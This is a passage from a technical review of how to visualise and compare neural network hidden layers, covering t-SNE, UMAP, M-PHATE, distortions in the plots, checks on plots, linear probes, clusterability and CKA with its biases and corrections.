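| UMAP, random | 0.14–0.41 | 0.21–0.24 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.28–0.66 | 0.92–0.98 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.18–0.36 | 0.06–0.33 |

The points' starting positions explain far more of the difference between t-SNE and UMAP plots than the choice of method does. In a test with 7,000 points around a circle, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP a torn web when the starting positions were random. Both recovered the circle when the starting positions were based on the data.

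In *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, Kobak and Berens (2019) respond to the objection that a PCA start adds structure of its own by arguing that random starts are worse, because the arrangement of clusters then often depends on the seed. This is a good reason to use PCA when the data has a few dominant directions. A PCA start helps less for a penultimate layer with equally spaced classes, because the leading PCA plane is arbitrary there, and so which clusters end up next to each other means little under any start.

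### Comparing layers and training steps

Separate runs of t-SNE don't share axes. Rotating or reflecting a finished plot doesn't change the distances between dots, so the result is an equally good solution, as Li and Mossel note. If the cars are on the left for one layer and on the right for the next, the switch doesn't necessarily reflect any change in the network. Rotating one plot to match the other only partly solves the problem, since a new seed can also rearrange the clusters.

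Plots are easier to compare when every run starts from the same layout. Rauber and colleagues did this for successive layers, and Böhm and colleagues used a shared PCA layout to align plots from different methods. The points can still shift for reasons unrelated to the network.

A joint embedding runs the algorithm once on all the layers or training steps, so every point appears in the same plot. This requires meaningful distances between any two points. Activation vectors from one layer at two training steps have the same units as coordinates, but a layer of 64 units and one of 128 have no coordinates in common. Even where distances exist, an ordinary neighbour embedding may mostly show how each item changes over time and show little of how the items relate to one another.

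### M-PHATE: a plot of hidden units

In *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019) designed M-PHATE, a joint embedding for training. Each dot is one hidden unit at one point in training, not an input image, so a network of 192 units recorded at 300 epochs (passes through the training data) gives 57,600 dots. A cluster is a set of units that respond alike, so it doesn't directly show whether the classes are separate.

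The program describes each unit by a list of p numbers, its outputs for p sample images. It subtracts each list's mean and divides by the standard deviation, so that only the pattern of responses counts. Every unit's list has the same length, whatever the width of its layer.

The program links these lists in two ways. Within an epoch, it links units with similar responses, using a width that adapts to each unit's neighbourhood. Across epochs, it links each unit only to itself, with a weight that falls as its responses change:

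exp(−‖T(τ, i) − T(υ, i)‖² / ε²).

Here T(τ, i) is the list for unit i at epoch τ, υ is another epoch and ε is a fixed width. Different units at different epochs have no direct link. Dividing each dot's link weights by their sum gives the probabilities of a random walk over the whole graph. PHATE, an existing plotting method, compares where walks of several steps from each dot are likely to end, and places dots with similar destinations close together.

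Gigante and colleagues tested M-PHATE on a perceptron with three hidden layers of 64 units, trained on MNIST. The dots made large jumps in early epochs and small ones later, and units that responded most to the same digit gradually gathered. M-PHATE preserved 26% of each unit's ten nearest neighbours within an epoch and 95% of its nearest epochs. Ordinary t-SNE, run on all the lists at once, preserved 6% and 96%. It showed how each unit changed over time but lost nearly all the information about which units were alike. M-PHATE kept much more of that information, though it still misplaced most of the close neighbours within an epoch. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) extends the approach to recurrent networks, which process sequences.

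In the first case study, on forgetting, Gigante and colleagues trained a perceptron with two hidden layers of 400 units on five pairs of digits, one pair after another. They compared two optimisers, Adagrad and Adam, and a method that replays some earlier examples. They also varied whether the network had a separate output for each pair, used one two-way output for all pairs, or had to choose among all ten digits. In the networks that forgot most, the structure of the plot collapsed when the task changed. They measured this by clustering the dots before and after each change and scoring how well the two groupings agreed. Better agreement went with lower final validation loss, with a correlation of about −0.94.

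That correlation depends mostly on the ten-digit setting, where the losses were by far the highest and the agreement lowest. The nine averages in their table give a correlation of about −0.95, but it weakens to about −0.1 without the three for that setting. The plots seem to show severe forgetting, but there is little sign that they can be used to rank networks that forget less.

The second case study compared networks that generalise with networks that memorise. Gigante and colleagues trained eight perceptrons with three hidden layers of 128 units. One was a standard network, four had penalties on their weights or activations, and one used dropout, which switches off random units during training. Of the last two, one was trained on random labels and the other on images of random pixels. The more widely the units spread in the plot, the smaller the gap between training and validation loss,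 with a rank correlation of −0.98. Dropout gave the widest spread and random pixels the narrowest. The correlation was still −0.95 when they built the plots from training images alone, so a narrow spread might indicate poor generalisation without held-out data.

The layers were the same size in all eight networks, but penalties on activations, which are extra terms in the loss, made the units noticeably less varied. Changing the loss can therefore change how functions are divided among hidden units even when the layers stay fixed, though eight networks are too few to establish a general rule. M-PHATE was not designed to show whether changing the loss also changes how images cluster.

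## When is a cluster in the plot really there in the layer?

If a layer contains well-separated clusters, t-SNE will usually show them. Inferring the layer's structure from the plot is much riskier, because t-SNE can show the same wide gaps when the layer's clusters are barely farther apart than the images within each cluster.

### Clusters in the layer reach the plot

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that t-SNE separates clusters that meet three conditions. Within each cluster, most squared distances must be close to a common value. Between clusters, every squared distance must exceed that value by a factor that grows slowly with the number of points. No cluster can be much smaller than the average. Under these conditions, with high probability, any two dots from the same cluster are at most half as far apart after early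 exaggeration as either is from any dot outside the cluster.

t-SNE can separate two round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions if their centres are about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring logarithmic factors, even though each cloud has a radius of about √d. In 10,000 dimensions, that is a distance of about 10 between the centres of clouds with a radius of about 100. A random linear projection would need a distance comparable to the radius.

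Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) showed in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that the dots of a cluster contract at an exponential rate during early exaggeration. Their proof does not rule out two clusters landing on the same spot, though they argue that this is extremely unlikely from a random start. When they ran t-SNE on 10,000 MNIST digits, early exaggeration did nearly all the clustering, and the later steps mostly rearranged the result.

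Both proofs cover only early exaggeration and let the exaggeration factor grow with the number of points, whereas most programs keep it fixed. Linderman and Steinerberger estimate that the usual settings meet their conditions up to about 20,000 points. Li and Mossel add that the guarantees apply to a finished plot only if the later steps do not undo the separation.

Linderman and Steinerberger also argue that if the data are clustered, they contain at least as many clusters as the plot shows separately. But they define a cluster by t-SNE's neighbour probabilities rather than by distances, so clusters with almost no gap between them can meet the definition.

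### The same plot from weaker clusters

The silhouette score measures how far apart clusters are compared with their spread. For one image, let a be its average distance to the other images in its cluster and b its average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. Its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score for the whole dataset is the average over all images. A score near 1 means tight clusters far apart, a score near 0 means almost no gap, and a negative score means that images tend to lie closer to another cluster than to their own.

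Suppose the squared distance is 1 between any two images in the same cluster and 4 between images in different clusters. The distances are then 1 and 2, so the silhouette score is 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to √101 ≈ 10.05 and √104 ≈ 10.20 and lowers the score to 0.015, but t-SNE treats the two datasets as identical.

This follows from the exponential in the neighbour probabilities. Adding a constant C to a squared distance d² gives

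exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²).

The factor exp(−C / 2σ²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Take an image with one neighbour at a squared distance of 1 and another at 4, and let 2σ² = 3. The exponentials are 0.717 and 0.264, so the neighbours' shares are 0.731 and 0.269. Adding 100 to both squared distances reduces the exponentials to about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁵, but the shares are still 0.731 and 0.269. The same holds for any σ, so the perplexity search also finds the same widths. t-SNE's objective depends on the activation vectors only through these shares, so any given layout gets the same score for both datasets.

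Giving each image a new axis of its own and moving it √(C/2) along that axis adds a constant C to every squared distance, because any two images differ on two of the new axes and each axis contributes C/2. Random noise in a wide layer has nearly the same effect, because each image's noise points in its own direction. Bergam and colleagues generated two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions and found that the distances became nearly equal as the dimensions increased, while the t-SNE plot hardly changed. This can be useful, since the noise might otherwise hide the clusters, but the gap between clusters in the plot no longer reflects the gap in the layer.

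Bergam and colleagues used this property to prove that any clustered dataset has an "impostor" dataset with a silhouette score as close to zero as one likes and exactly the same t-SNE solutions. They built one from measurements of 2,638 blood cells in 50 dimensions. They shrank all the squared distances between cells, added 1 to each and computed a set of points with the new distances. The two plots were almost indistinguishable, although the impostor's clusters were far weaker. Reducing the data with PCA first, as many analysts do, breaks the exact match, but Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores.

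The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so each cell has the same nearest neighbours as before. Its clusters are weak, but they were in the data before t-SNE was applied. Whether they are "really there" depends on what the analyst wants to know. In the earlier example, a 1,000-unit layer has two classes whose centres are 20 apart, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Images of the same class are typically 44.7 apart and images of different classes 49.0, so the silhouette score is only about 0.09. Yet a boundary halfway between the centres would classify practically every image correctly. Classes can therefore have a low silhouette score and still barely overlap, and a t-SNE plot can show a wide gap between them even when they are not far apart compared with their spread.

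Plots can also mislead when all images in a layer are almost equally far apart. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. Depending on the changes, t-SNE produced strikingly different plots, and they proved that perturbations of this kind, however small, can lead to any plot that t-SNE is able to produce. They chose the changes deliberately, so ordinary noise would not produce an arbitrary plot, but the example shows that tiny differences in distance can be enough for a dramatic one. UMAP was similarly unstable on the same points.

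### Added points and outliers

A single extra point can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. They then added one point at the average of all the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot. A PCA plot of the same data still showed them.

The extra point does this because of the geometry of high dimensions. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, two points from the same cloud are about √4000 = 63 apart, but each is only about √2000 = 45 from the cloud's centre. If the two clouds are fairly close together, the added point is therefore the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. It gets a large share of each point's neighbour probabilities, which leaves less for the other points in that point's cluster.

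A similar attack worked on vectors from a trained network. Bergam and colleagues represented 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics by 1,024 numbers each, using the language model RoBERTa. They added 220 points, each an average of ten random articles and the centre of a large cluster. This halved the topics' silhouette score, a measure of their separation, in the t-SNE plot. Adding 1,100 distant outliers instead did not reduce the separation. Points at the average are unlikely to turn up among ordinary test images, but they could if an analyst plots class averages or blended images alongside the originals.

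The outliers did little harm because t-SNE assigns neighbours even to an isolated image and pulls it towards them. Bergam and colleagues proved that in any finished t-SNE plot of many points, the gap between one dot and all the others is at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest of the plot (or 3.3 units, if the rest is less than one unit wide). In practice, the ratio was seldom above 0.2. They also plotted 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent ones separate from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. An image that a network represents in a very unusual way may therefore look ordinary in a t-SNE plot.

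These results apply only partly to UMAP. Its plot of the impostor cells had similar clusters in different positions. Adding a single point affected UMAP less than t-SNE, although adding several could change the clusters' shapes considerably. UMAP also hid outliers, often deep inside a cluster, while t-SNE tended to leave them at the edge.

### What two dimensions cannot hold

Some errors would remain even in the best possible layout. Suppose more than three points are all equally far apart. t-SNE then assigns every pair the same probability, and a perfect plot would need equal distances between all the dots. At most three separate dots can be equally far apart on a page, so the only perfect plot puts them all in the same place.

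Li and Mossel proved that for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, which are almost equidistant, the best layout puts nearly all the dots in a tiny ball. Enlarging the plot does not help, because most dots would still be very close to dots that represent distant points. The proof assumes a fixed width σ for every point. With an ordinary perplexity, the program narrows the widths until small differences in distance matter, so the shrinkage is much weaker. In Li and Mossel's examples with a perplexity of 30, the shrinkage affected the finished plot only at very high dimensions, such as 100,000.

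They also ran t-SNE on 1,000 points from two opposite caps of a sphere in 20 dimensions. It separated the caps correctly, but when they coloured the dots by a different coordinate, they found no order within either cluster. A plot of a hidden layer could separate cats from dogs correctly while the positions of individual cats within the cat cluster mean almost nothing.

Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, ask whether any other method could do better. They represent the data as a graph that links neighbours, and look for a plot in which linked dots lie within some distance r of each other and unlinked dots lie farther apart. If an image has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of each other, no flat plot can meet this requirement, because at most five dots can lie within r of a central dot while staying more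 than r from one another.

They proved that for nearly all graphs, the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points. It grows almost as fast for typical graphs in which each point has only a few neighbours. This remains true even if the plot may place unlinked points somewhat closer together than r.

The theorem is more a warning about large datasets than a test of any one plot. For 10,000 points with 15 neighbours each, its formula gives a minimum below two dimensions, so it does not rule out a faithful two-dimensional plot. A trained layer may also have a simpler neighbour graph than a typical random one. As Snoeck and colleagues point out, their result concerns individual neighbourhoods, so it is compatible with Arora and colleagues' guarantee for whole clusters.

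### Common misreadings

The size of a cluster in a t-SNE plot is a poor guide to how varied the class is, though readers often treat it as one. Bioconductor's *Chapter 5 Visualization*, a guide for biologists, warns that t-SNE inflates dense clusters and compresses sparse ones. Because the perplexity is the same for every image, a tightly packed class can take up as much room as a diffuse one. This matters when comparing losses. Müller and colleagues used a linear projection, so they could see that label smoothing tightened the class clusters, a change that a t-SNE plot might have hidden.

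The arrangement of the clusters is no more reliable, since it depends heavily on the dots' starting positions. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* cites several warnings against inferring the distances between clusters from t-SNE or UMAP plots.

Relying on one setting is also risky. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, plotted cells from mouse embryos grown inside and outside the uterus. Certain groups of cells seemed to exist in only one of the two conditions at some numbers of neighbours but not at others. Repeating a plot with new seeds helps, but *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* found that some plots are extremely stable even though the method is fitting noise, so a cluster that appears with every seed may still be an artefact.

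Colouring by class can make a plot look tidier than it is. In a plot of handwritten digits, Chari and Pachter found dots from other digits inside clusters that seemed to belong to one digit. They suggest that dots drawn later may have hidden these. Colours also encourage readers to attribute clusters to whatever the colours represent. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* describes a UMAP plot of genome data from a large US study, coloured by self-reported race. Critics objected that its apparently distinct clusters falsely implied that race is biologically determined.

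Plotting only training images can also mislead because the separation may not extend to new images, as one of Müller and colleagues' plots showed. It is better to run UMAP afresh on held-out images alone than to add them to a finished plot, where they can take on a false structure. When Chari and Pachter mapped uniformly distributed random points onto a UMAP plot of cells, the points took on a structure resembling that of the cells.

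### The dispute over the elephant

Biologists disagree about how much these distortions matter. They often use t-SNE and UMAP to plot the gene activity of single cells, and Chari and Pachter argued that such plots are counterproductive even for exploring data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest in the plot. The Jaccard distance between the two lists, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, was more than 0.7 on average. A distance of 0.7 means the lists share about 14 of their 30 neighbours.

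They also trained a network called Picasso to arrange the cells in the shape of an elephant while roughly preserving the distances between them. They then measured how well each plot preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant plot did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, and better on spread.

Another of their tests resembles a comparison between two networks. They merged two collections of pancreas cells with each of two algorithms. Both algorithms mixed the collections to a similar degree in the full data, but in the UMAP plots one result looked well mixed and the other unmixed. Someone who compared only the plots would have concluded that one algorithm worked much better.

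Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that its two measures test only whether a plot preserves distances. They added measures of neighbourhoods and clusters, and tested all the methods on three datasets.

| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Cell type agrees with that of the ten nearest dots | Over 90% | Under 62% |
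| True ten nearest neighbours kept | Over 15%, under 40% | Under 5% |

In a t-SNE or UMAP plot, then, most of the dots nearest a cell are of the same type but are not its nearest neighbours in the original data. The cell types in these datasets came from earlier clustering, which could have favoured methods that show clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the test on simulated cells whose true types they knew, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types.

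The reply makes a good case that the plots are not arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the gaps in them are the right size. Lause and colleagues found that the silhouette scores of the cell types were much higher in the plots than in the full data. They suggest that distances in high dimensions are a poor guide to structure and that preserving them may be undesirable. The higher scores also have a less favourable explanation. Under Bergam and colleagues' theorem, t-SNE would draw the same gaps even if the clusters were far weaker. The cell types can be real even if the plot exaggerates how distinct they are.

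Chari and Pachter want analysts to replace the plots with targeted measurements in the full data. Lause and colleagues would keep the plots for forming hypotheses, which analysts would then check in the full data, but they agree that nobody should base quantitative analysis on the two coordinates. A 2025 review by De Bodt and colleagues takes a similar position. Its many authors include Kobak and McInnes, the first author of the UMAP paper.

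That rule seems reasonable for hidden layers when the hypothesis is about an unexpected group that researchers can confirm by looking at the images, such as the light and dark house numbers. It gives less support to the common practice of placing t-SNE plots of two networks side by side. Those comparisons are meant to show how strongly each network separates classes that are already known, which is what the plots are worst at showing.

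### Checking a plot

Most of these checks need only the activation vectors, the class labels and the plotting program.

1. Compute the silhouette score of the same groups in the layer and in the plot. If it is 0.05 in the layer and 0.7 in the plot, the method has widened the gaps. Since a low score in a wide layer can be compatible with perfect classification, the other checks are needed to decide whether the groups are distinct at all.

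2. For each image, find the ten nearest neighbours in the layer and the ten nearest dots. Count how many images appear in both lists, and how many in each list share the image's class. If the classes are much purer in the plot, it makes them look cleaner than they are.

3. Run a clustering algorithm on the full activation vectors and compare its groups with those in the plot. The algorithm should not depend on the same information as the plot. Linderman and Steinerberger warn against using t-SNE to confirm spectral clustering, or the reverse, because early exaggeration behaves much like spectral clustering. Chari and Pachter note that common software for single-cell data passes one neighbour graph to both the clustering and the plotting program, so their agreement proves little.

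4. Look for the gap in a linear projection. Draw a line between the centres of the two clusters using half of the images, then project the other half onto it. If two groups appear there as well, the gap is in the layer. For clusters found in the plot itself, make the plot from the first half only and assign each remaining image to the nearer centre in a direction other than the one being tested, or by some visible property of the images. Otherwise the assignment creates a gap of its own.

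5. Repeat the plot with several perplexities, seeds and random subsets of the images. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) used random resampling in this way and found that distances varied much more in UMAP plots than in t-SNE plots, although the two preserved neighbourhoods about equally well on average.

6. Make a control plot from scrambled data. Shuffle each unit's outputs among the images, separately for each unit, so that the units no longer vary together. If the plot still shows similar clusters, they are not evidence of groups in the layer.

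7. Hide the colours and mark the clusters by eye before revealing the classes. When the colours are back, draw the dots in random order so that no class covers another, and look at the images in any unexpected cluster.

8. Use software to locate the distorted parts of the plot. scDEED flags dubious embeddings and helps to choose settings for t-SNE and UMAP. The package described in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* highlights neighbourhoods that the plot has broken apart. Both come from single-cell biology, so an analyst would first need to test them on activation vectors.

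## How can two networks' layers be compared without a plot?

Researchers can compare two networks' layers by computing scores from the full activation vectors. Most of the evidence on architecture and loss relies on four of these scores: a variance ratio, linear probe accuracy, clusterability and CKA. CKA compares two layers directly, while the other three are computed for one layer at a time. Side-by-side t-SNE plots are a poor way to judge which of two networks separates its classes better, because t-SNE can draw the same gaps for very different layers.

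### Spread within and between classes

Let W be the average squared distance of an activation vector from the centre of its class, and T its average squared distance from the centre of all the data. The share of the variance that lies between classes is

R² = 1 − W/T.

Suppose a layer has one unit, which outputs 0 and 2 for two cats and 6 and 8 for two dogs. The class centres are 1 and 7, so W = 1. The overall centre is 4, so T = 10 and R² = 0.9. If each class's outputs all equalled its centre, R² would be 1.

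*Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a version based on the angles between activation vectors. When all classes are equally common, this is equivalent to scaling every vector to length 1 and then applying the formula above.

R² counts variance in every direction, including directions that don't affect later layers. In the earlier example of a 1,000-unit layer, W is 1,000 and T is 1,100, so R² is only 0.09 even though the two classes barely overlap. A class that forms two distant clusters, like the light and dark house numbers, also lowers R², even if both clusters are far from every other class.

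### Linear probes

A linear probe measures how well flat boundaries can separate the classes. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, freeze the network, take the activation vector h from one layer and train only the weights W and biases b of a new classifier,

softmax(Wh + b).

The result is the probe's error on held-out images. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the error fell from 99% on the pixels to 94% after the first residual block (a group of layers whose output is added to its input) and 31% after the last.

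A linear probe can be more accurate on a deeper layer even though that layer contains no more information about the class. Each block computes its output from the previous block's output, so it can't add information and can only make it easier for a linear classifier to use. Suppose two units output (0, 0) and (1, 1) for two cats, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) for two dogs. No straight line separates the cats from the dogs, so a probe gets at most three of the four right. If the next layer keeps both numbers and adds a third unit, h_3 = max(0, h_1 + h_2 − 1), then h_1 + h_2 − 2h_3 is 0 for both cats and 1 for both dogs, so a probe on this layer can get all four right.

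A failed probe therefore shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that layer, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out. A successful probe needs a baseline. When Alain and Bengio tested an untrained convolutional network on MNIST, its random layers cut the probe error from 8% to 2%. Belinkov's survey, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), likewise notes that probes can decode a lot from random features, so researchers should compare trained features with random ones.

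The probe may also memorise its training examples, especially in a wide layer. To detect this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) adds a control task with random labels, which the probe can learn only by memorising. A probe is selective if it does well on the real task and badly on the control. In one test, labelling words by part of speech, a layer of the language model ELMo gave about the same accuracy as a random representation but much higher selectivity.

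### Clusterability

Clustering algorithms receive no labels, so they can find only groups that are already separate in the layer. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) trained networks on broad classes and tested whether clustering could recover the narrower classes inside each one. One of their datasets had 13 broad classes, each containing four ImageNet classes. The researchers scaled every activation vector to length 1 and used an algorithm that starts with each image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variance.

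They scored the clusters in two ways. Purity labels each cluster with its most common class and counts the share of images that this gets right:

purity = (1/n) Σ_c max_k n_ck,

where n_ck is the number of images of class k in cluster c. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) uses I, the amount that knowing an image's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its class:

AMI = (I − E) / (½(H_clusters + H_classes) − E).

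The two H terms are the entropies of the clusters and classes, and E is the average I when images are assigned at random to clusters of the same sizes. A perfect match scores 1, and a random assignment scores about 0.

Suppose an algorithm splits three cats and three dogs into a cluster of two cats and a dog and a cluster of two dogs and a cat. Purity is 4/6, or 0.67, which is the lowest possible score for two groups of three. The mutual information I is 0.082 bits and its expected value by chance, E, is 0.174 bits, so the adjusted mutual information (AMI) is (0.082 − 0.174) / (1 − 0.174) = −0.11, slightly worse than chance. If every image had its own cluster, purity would be 1 and AMI would be 0. Purity is therefore comparable between networks only when the number of clusters is the same.

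Clusterability can be low even when a probe separates the classes easily. For example, a line may perfectly separate two long, thin clouds lying side by side, but a clustering algorithm may cut both of them across the middle. In one ResNet-50, Nguyen and Kornblith found that probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth, while AMI and purity generally rose but fluctuated within residual blocks. Two networks with similar AMI can also group the images differently, as can repeat runs of one network.

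### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing two layers. The layers can have different numbers of units, but they must process the same images. Let X hold one layer's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's mean. The table K = XXᵀ then lists how similar the layer makes each pair of images, and L = YYᵀ does the same for the other layer. Linear CKA is

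CKA = Σ_ij K_ij L_ij / √(Σ_ij K_ij² · Σ_ij L_ij²).

It equals 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when no unit in one layer correlates with any unit in the other.

For example, layer X might have two units that output (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) for four images. The first unit might separate animals from vehicles, and the second light backgrounds from dark ones. Layer Y has only the animal unit, with outputs 1, 1, −1 and −1. K and L contain the dot products between each pair of images' outputs in X and Y, respectively. The sum of K_ij L_ij is 16, the squares of K sum to 32 and the squares of L sum to 16, so CKA is 16/√(32 × 16), or about 0.71.

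Rotating X changes its columns but not the table. If R is a rotation, then RRᵀ is the identity matrix, and

(XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

Tripling every output doesn't change CKA, because it multiplies K by 9, and so multiplies both the top and bottom of the CKA formula by 9. Swapping units doesn't change CKA either, which matters because nothing makes two training runs use the same unit for the same feature.

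Stretching a single unit does change the score. If only the background unit's outputs triple, CKA falls from 0.71 to 0.11, although the next layer could undo the change by dividing its weights for that unit by 3. Kornblith and Norouzi defend this sensitivity. A score that ignored every reversible linear change would be useless for layers with at least as many units as images, because it would generally rate all such layers as equally similar. But CKA mostly reflects high-variance directions, so a feature with little variance, like the odd and even sums in Lampinen and colleagues' perceptron, barely affects it.

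Two networks can therefore compute the same outputs and still have a CKA below 1. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) proved this for a network of linear layers that learns to reproduce its input. Each training run leaves the hidden features stretched in a way that depends on the initial weights. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removes this stretch, but more data does not. In another idealised model, they showed that two training objectives can produce distances between inputs that have the same order but different sizes. Every input then has the same nearest neighbours in both networks, yet CKA stays below 1. Counting shared neighbours alongside CKA helps distinguish this case from a real rearrangement.

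### Outlying images

A single image far from the rest can dominate CKA. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived what happens when researchers compare a layer with a copy in which some of the images have moved very far away. If one image of average distance from the centre moves, CKA approaches

√D / (n − 1),

where n is the number of images and D is the layer's effective number of dimensions. D equals (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components. With 10,000 images and D = 25, the limit is 0.0005, even though 9,999 of the activation vectors are the same.

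This happens only if the single image moves a long way. Davari and colleagues also moved a whole class in the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, in a direction that kept the classes as separable as before. CKA between the original and altered features dropped quickly towards 0, but the same linear classifier still labelled more than 90% of the images correctly in both versions. They also retrained the network so that a map of the CKA between its layers looked like a Christmas tree or a sword. Accuracy was 85.9% before retraining and at least 85.3% afterwards.

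These changes were deliberate, but ordinary training can produce similar ones. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) found that many consecutive layers of very deep or wide networks have almost the same CKA tables because of a small group of images with similar backgrounds and very large activations. These images had blue backgrounds in one run and white backgrounds in another. Removing the most extreme 10% of images eliminated the effect in all three runs of a 164-layer network, and in one run removing 1% was enough. A few images can thus raise CKA between layers of the same network and lower it between runs. An easy check is to leave out the images with the longest activation vectors and compute CKA again.

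### Width, depth and chance

Unrelated layers do not score 0 on ordinary CKA. The diagonal of each table holds every image's similarity to itself, which is always positive, so the diagonals agree even when nothing else does. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data. For two layers of P units each, it simplifies to

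CKA ≈ P / (P + n + 1).

Wide networks can look more alike than narrow ones just because they are wide. With 2,000 images, two unrelated layers of 100 units score about 0.05, two of 1,000 units score about 0.33, and two flattened convolutional layers with 4,096 values each score 0.67.

Debiased CKA removes the contribution of the diagonals, so unrelated layers score 0 on average. Murphy and colleagues compared image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Shuffling the recordings so they no longer matched the pictures hardly changed ordinary CKA but correctly reduced debiased CKA to zero. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that ordinary CKA can even rise when researchers add noise to a representation.

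Another correction works for any similarity score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the images in one of the layers 200 times and recompute the score each time. They then find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed, and report

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)),

where s is the original score. If s is 0.75 and τ is 0.68, the corrected score is 0.22.

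Depth causes a similar problem because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 10-layer networks have 100 pairs of layers and two 100-layer networks have 10,000, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the whole search after each shuffle. They applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, after earlier work had found that such models become more alike as they improve. The correlation between CKA and the language model's performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between the share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common and the language model's performance stayed near 0.85.

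Shi and colleagues argue that the correction itself may have caused much of the fall in CKA's correlation. They show that the average CKA after shuffling is exactly

√(D_A D_B) / (n − 1),

where D_A and D_B are the effective dimensions of the two layers. With 2,000 images, two layers of 1,000 units with an effective dimension of 25 have a chance level of about 0.01, compared with 0.33 for random data of the same width. In a search over all layers, the pair with the highest chance level can set τ even if the best match is somewhere else. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction turned CKA's trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its sign.

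To compare architectures or losses, it seems safest to choose the layers beforehand and use debiased CKA, which has a chance level of zero for every pair of layers. The score can still be too low if researchers record only some of a layer's units, as Chun and colleagues found in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025). By their approximation, recording 24 units from each of two layers with an intrinsic dimension of 25 would halve the score.

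### Separating architecture from loss

When two networks differ in several ways, none of these scores can identify what made their features differ. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compares 64 ready-made vision models and notes that their objectives, architectures, sizes and training data are often correlated. If most of the models with one objective also share an architecture, for example, it is hard to know which of the two made their features alike.

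The solution is to train every architecture with every loss on the same data. The numbers in this table are invented. Each is the R² of the penultimate layer, averaged over five seeds.

| Invented R² values | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Residual network | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.75 | |

The main effect of architecture is the difference between the row averages, 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. The main effect of the loss is the difference between the column averages, 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30. But switching to squared error adds 0.20 in the plain network and 0.40 in the residual one, so someone who tested only the plain network would have found half the effect that the loss has in the residual network. The difference between the two gains, 0.20, is the interaction. Without it, the residual network with squared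 error would have scored 0.70 instead of 0.90.

The size of a main effect also depends on which losses and architectures the researchers chose to compare. Either factor would look unimportant if the versions compared were very similar.

Each of the four combinations needs its own tuning. A learning rate that suits cross-entropy might leave a squared-error network badly trained, and the poor training could be mistaken for an effect of the loss on the features. In their study of losses, Kornblith and colleagues tested each set of settings in three training runs, scored the results on held-out images, and then trained eight final networks per loss. Researchers should also compare networks with similar accuracy, since a more accurate network may separate the classes better simply because it has learned the task better.

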